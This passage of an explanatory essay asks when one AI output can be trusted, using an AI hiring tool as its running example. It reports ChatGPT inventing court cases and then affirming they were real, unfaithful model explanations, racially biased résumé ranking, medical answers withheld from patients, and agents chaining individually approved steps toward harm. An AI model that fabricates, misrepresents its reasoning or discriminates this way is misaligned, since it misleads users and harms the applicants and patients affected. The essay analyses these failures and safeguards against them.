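The recruiter could narrow the group further, to people from retail who hold a forklift licence, or to those who also live nearby. Each step makes the group more like the applicant but leaves fewer people in it, until the error rate is based on three or four hires. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. It has no general solution, so there is often no single correct figure for how reliable one output is. Reporting results by group, as Article 13 sometimes requires, helps if someone has chosen the relevant groups. A report by sex and race would not have shown the difference between warehouse and retail workers.

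### Whether a track record is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a source's good record is enough to justify relying on it, or whether the user also needs reasons she can examine. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts with the case for relying on the record alone. If an AI system is reliably better than you at a task, then whenever you let your own opinion change its answer, you risk replacing a better judgement with a worse one. On this view, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, you should let the system's answer replace your own reasons entirely.

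Lange raises three objections. The system may have missed something the user knows, and its good record makes her assume it has already considered everything. People who get most of their information through AI may also lose the ability to notice when it misleads them. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing else to rely on.

Lange concludes that the output of a reliable system should count as a contributory reason, which the user adds to her own. By default she should defer to it. She should withhold or revisit her deference if

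- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The recruiter would get the first or second ground from the retail figures and could get the fourth by calling a former employer.

The two views can lead to different decisions even when the AI is much better than the person. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of its proposed rejections, the recruiter is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. As before, losing a capable supervisor is ten times as bad as wasting an interview.

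If the recruiter ignores her own opinion, each rejection has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected cost of letting it stand is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, compared with 0.95 for an interview, so she should approve them all. If she counts her own opinion and it favours the applicant, the chance that the rejection is wrong becomes

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 11\%$$

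Letting the rejection stand now has an expected loss of 1.09, compared with 0.89 for an interview, so she should interview the applicant. The tool is still probably right, but an 11% risk of losing a good supervisor is too high.

That conclusion depends on her spotting the tool's errors. If she still wrongly favours 30% of the people the tool rightly rejects, her opinion should change the decision only if she is right in at least 57% of the cases the tool gets wrong. People and AI tend to fail on the same cases, so she may not reach that figure.

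Experiments give the defenders of preemption some support. In the judgements that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people would have done better on average by always following the AI. Lange's default of deferring partly guards against mistaken overrides, but almost any reviewer can think of something the tool might not have considered. A company could ask reviewers to record which of the four grounds they are using, and later check which kinds of override tended to be right.

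The reasons a language model gives for an answer may have played no part in producing it. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations left out what had actually determined the answer. The user therefore needs reasons that she can check against something other than the model.

If accuracy is all that matters, a long and relevant track record may be enough. Lange says that some clinically validated tools for reading medical images come close, though few current systems would qualify. But a rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs a claim about herself that she can show to be false, and the tool's track record doesn't give her one.

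### Proofs, physics problems and people

Mathematics is the clearest case in which a single output contains the evidence needed to support it. A proof assistant such as Lean includes a small program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Someone who distrusts the AI company can run the checker herself. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a famous mathematician, a student or a language model, or on how often that source has been wrong. Chandra and colleagues note that people without formal mathematical expertise prompted some of the AI agents that solved open problems.

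A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Suppose the warehouse company has a proof that its scheduling software never gives a worker two shifts on the same date. If the software dates each shift by its start, the proof can be correct even though someone who works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. could start another shift immediately, which the company meant to prevent.

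Physics calculations are less certain. For *TheoPhysEval*, experts contributed 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are hard to guess. A leading specialist would typically need about a day or less to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access, it still scored 92%.

Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so the result depends on the answer key. After the final runs, they found that two questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so the key accepts every convention the AI agents used.

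Faulty questions, answer keys and grading have distorted other physics tests much more. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that six widely used benchmarks had marked wrong. One benchmark gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because its key listed the same value as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the question, the key or the grading was at fault in 148 of 152 cases. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%.

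Some of that rise may come from the method. The physicists dropped 86 of the 202 questions. On this test, they looked for flaws only among questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Even so, the audit shows how far a measured error rate can be from the real one when the answer key contains errors.

Ansari and colleagues could correct the keys because a physicist can redo a calculation, but nobody can check the applicant's 70% chance of staying a year that way. If she leaves after a month, the estimate may still have been sound, since it allowed a 30% chance that she would leave within the year. If the company rejects her, nobody finds out whether she would have stayed. And if a manager wrongly rates a good supervisor as poor, a validity study will count the tool's correct prediction as an error, and no calculation can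 show that the rating was wrong.

| Output | What supports it | How to check this one output |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The proof | Run the checker and read the statement being proved |
| Answer to a physics problem | The calculation | Redo it, preferably by another method |
| Date of a forklift licence | A record | Compare it with the form or ask the issuer |
| Finding from a study | The publication | Find the study and read it |
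| 70% chance of staying a year | Results for similar people | No direct check; test many such predictions |

Better models should make fewer mistakes with dates and citations. They may improve less at predicting who will stay, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a partner's job offer in another city. A near-perfect score in physics is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool assesses people.

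### Three conditions for relying on an output

Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions that must all hold between a particular user and a particular output before the user has good grounds to rely on it. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another.

Epistemic humility means that the system indicates the limits of an answer, tells the user what to do about them, and repeats the warning if asked again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. A warning in the first answer would have helped little if the second had withdrawn it.

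Epistemic access means the user can see which evidence supports which claim, find out why the system chose that evidence, and challenge the result. A list of citations isn't enough if checking each one takes an hour of legal research.

Resistance to epistemic injustice means the system doesn't discount what people know because of who they are. Karnatak and colleagues cite a 2024 study of three models that match résumés to job descriptions. The researchers changed only the names, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons by race. A recruiter who works from the top of a list ranked by such a model may never see some candidates' qualifications.

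This third condition also applies to output restrictions. In a test of medical questions, five models gave more complete guidance on the same case when the question appeared to come from a physician rather than a patient. An automated grader found no harmful omission in 73% of the answers that a physician judged harmful. A safety test that relies on such a grader would reward the model for withholding help that a patient needed.

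Two of the conditions would have helped the woman ranked 212th. A warning that the model had not verified the study would have given the recruiter a reason to check it, and a requirement to link to the source would have shown that there was none. But Karnatak and colleagues offer principles without thresholds or a way to score them, so a regulator couldn't yet use them as a legal test. Some vendors will also refuse to reveal how their systems choose sources. In that case, Karnatak and colleagues say, nobody should present the system as trustworthy for high-stakes use unless it offers another way to audit or contest its answers.

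### A mandatory "undetermined"

In high-stakes uses, Jülich would allow a system to assert or deny a claim only if it also produced a certificate, a package of evidence that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise the system would have to answer "undetermined".

For a score with a cut-off, the system calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain the true score. With a cut-off of 70, a range of 72 to 78 supports a yes and a range of 61 to 68 supports a no. A range of 66 to 74 supports neither, even though its midpoint is 70. When the system can't answer, it must also report why: the evidence is too weak, the case is outside its scope, its calculation doesn't settle the question, or it ran out of computing time.

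Jülich proves that a system can't do without the third answer unless it can settle every case within its declared scope. A tool that must always answer yes or no will sometimes answer without support. The warehouse tool does this whenever it ranks one applicant 200th and another 201st on scores it can't really tell apart.

Frequent abstention is the most obvious drawback. Karnatak and colleagues report on AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a fixed collection of reports. When it had about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users began to read a refusal as information about the evidence. At the warehouse company, a rate of 40% would leave the recruiter with 400 files to decide by herself, or 20 hours of work at three minutes each.

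Abstention can also fall unevenly across groups. Jülich accepts statistical guarantees as part of a certificate, and these depend on how much data there is. Suppose the tool may assert that someone will probably stay only if the whole margin of error lies above 65%, and that it estimates a 70% chance for two applicants:

| | Similar people in the data | Margin of error | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
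| Applicant from a common background | 1,000 | 67% to 73% | Asserted |
| Applicant from a rare background | 50 | 57% to 83% | Undetermined |

The second answer is honest, but if undetermined files wait another two weeks, most of the people waiting will be from rare backgrounds. Jülich recommends tracking abstentions by group and guaranteeing a timely review. A bias audit could track the abstentions if it counted "undetermined" as a separate outcome.

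The calculations require a lot of computing power, and for large networks the guaranteed ranges are often too wide to be useful. Jülich acknowledges this by calling the full scheme an ideal and suggesting a checking layer around an ordinary model. Vendors could also lower their reported abstentions by declaring a narrower scope. A certificate shows only that an answer meets the declared standard, so a certified answer can still be wrong if the training data are biased or the standard is poor.

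### Independent confirmation before an action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes leaving the AI's reasoning unrestricted but removing its power to carry out designated actions alone. Institutions already treat powerful professionals this way. For example, a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug only with a valid registration, whatever her reasoning.

An AI agent that wants to prescribe one would first declare its intention and receive a unique request number. It would then collect confirmations from separate systems that hold the patient's record, check for drug interactions and verify the prescriber's licence. Each system digitally signs its confirmation, ties it to the request number and gives it an expiry time. A fixed rule then refuses the request unless the evidence is complete. The agent can't forge a confirmation because it doesn't have the other systems'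 keys, and outsiders can use a log to re-check the decision later.

The warehouse company could require similar confirmations before it sends a rejection. It could check the applicant database to confirm that the assessment belongs to this applicant, which would catch two swapped files, and a library catalogue to confirm that any cited study exists. The Hallam and Pryce study would fail the catalogue check, so the company would not send the email.

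A signature proves who confirmed a fact, but the fact may still be false. If the catalogue lists a fake paper, the check will pass. A fact can also change between the confirmation and the action, so confirmations have to expire quickly. Each check adds delay and engineering work, which makes sense for a prescription but may not for every routine email. Salfeld-Nebgen also points out that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that each have the right confirmations.

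The scheme works best for facts that some institution already records. The company can't use a registry to confirm that an applicant will make a poor supervisor. For that kind of claim, it could at most require the tool to show its results for people with a similar background, and how many of them there were, before anyone rejects the applicant without an interview.
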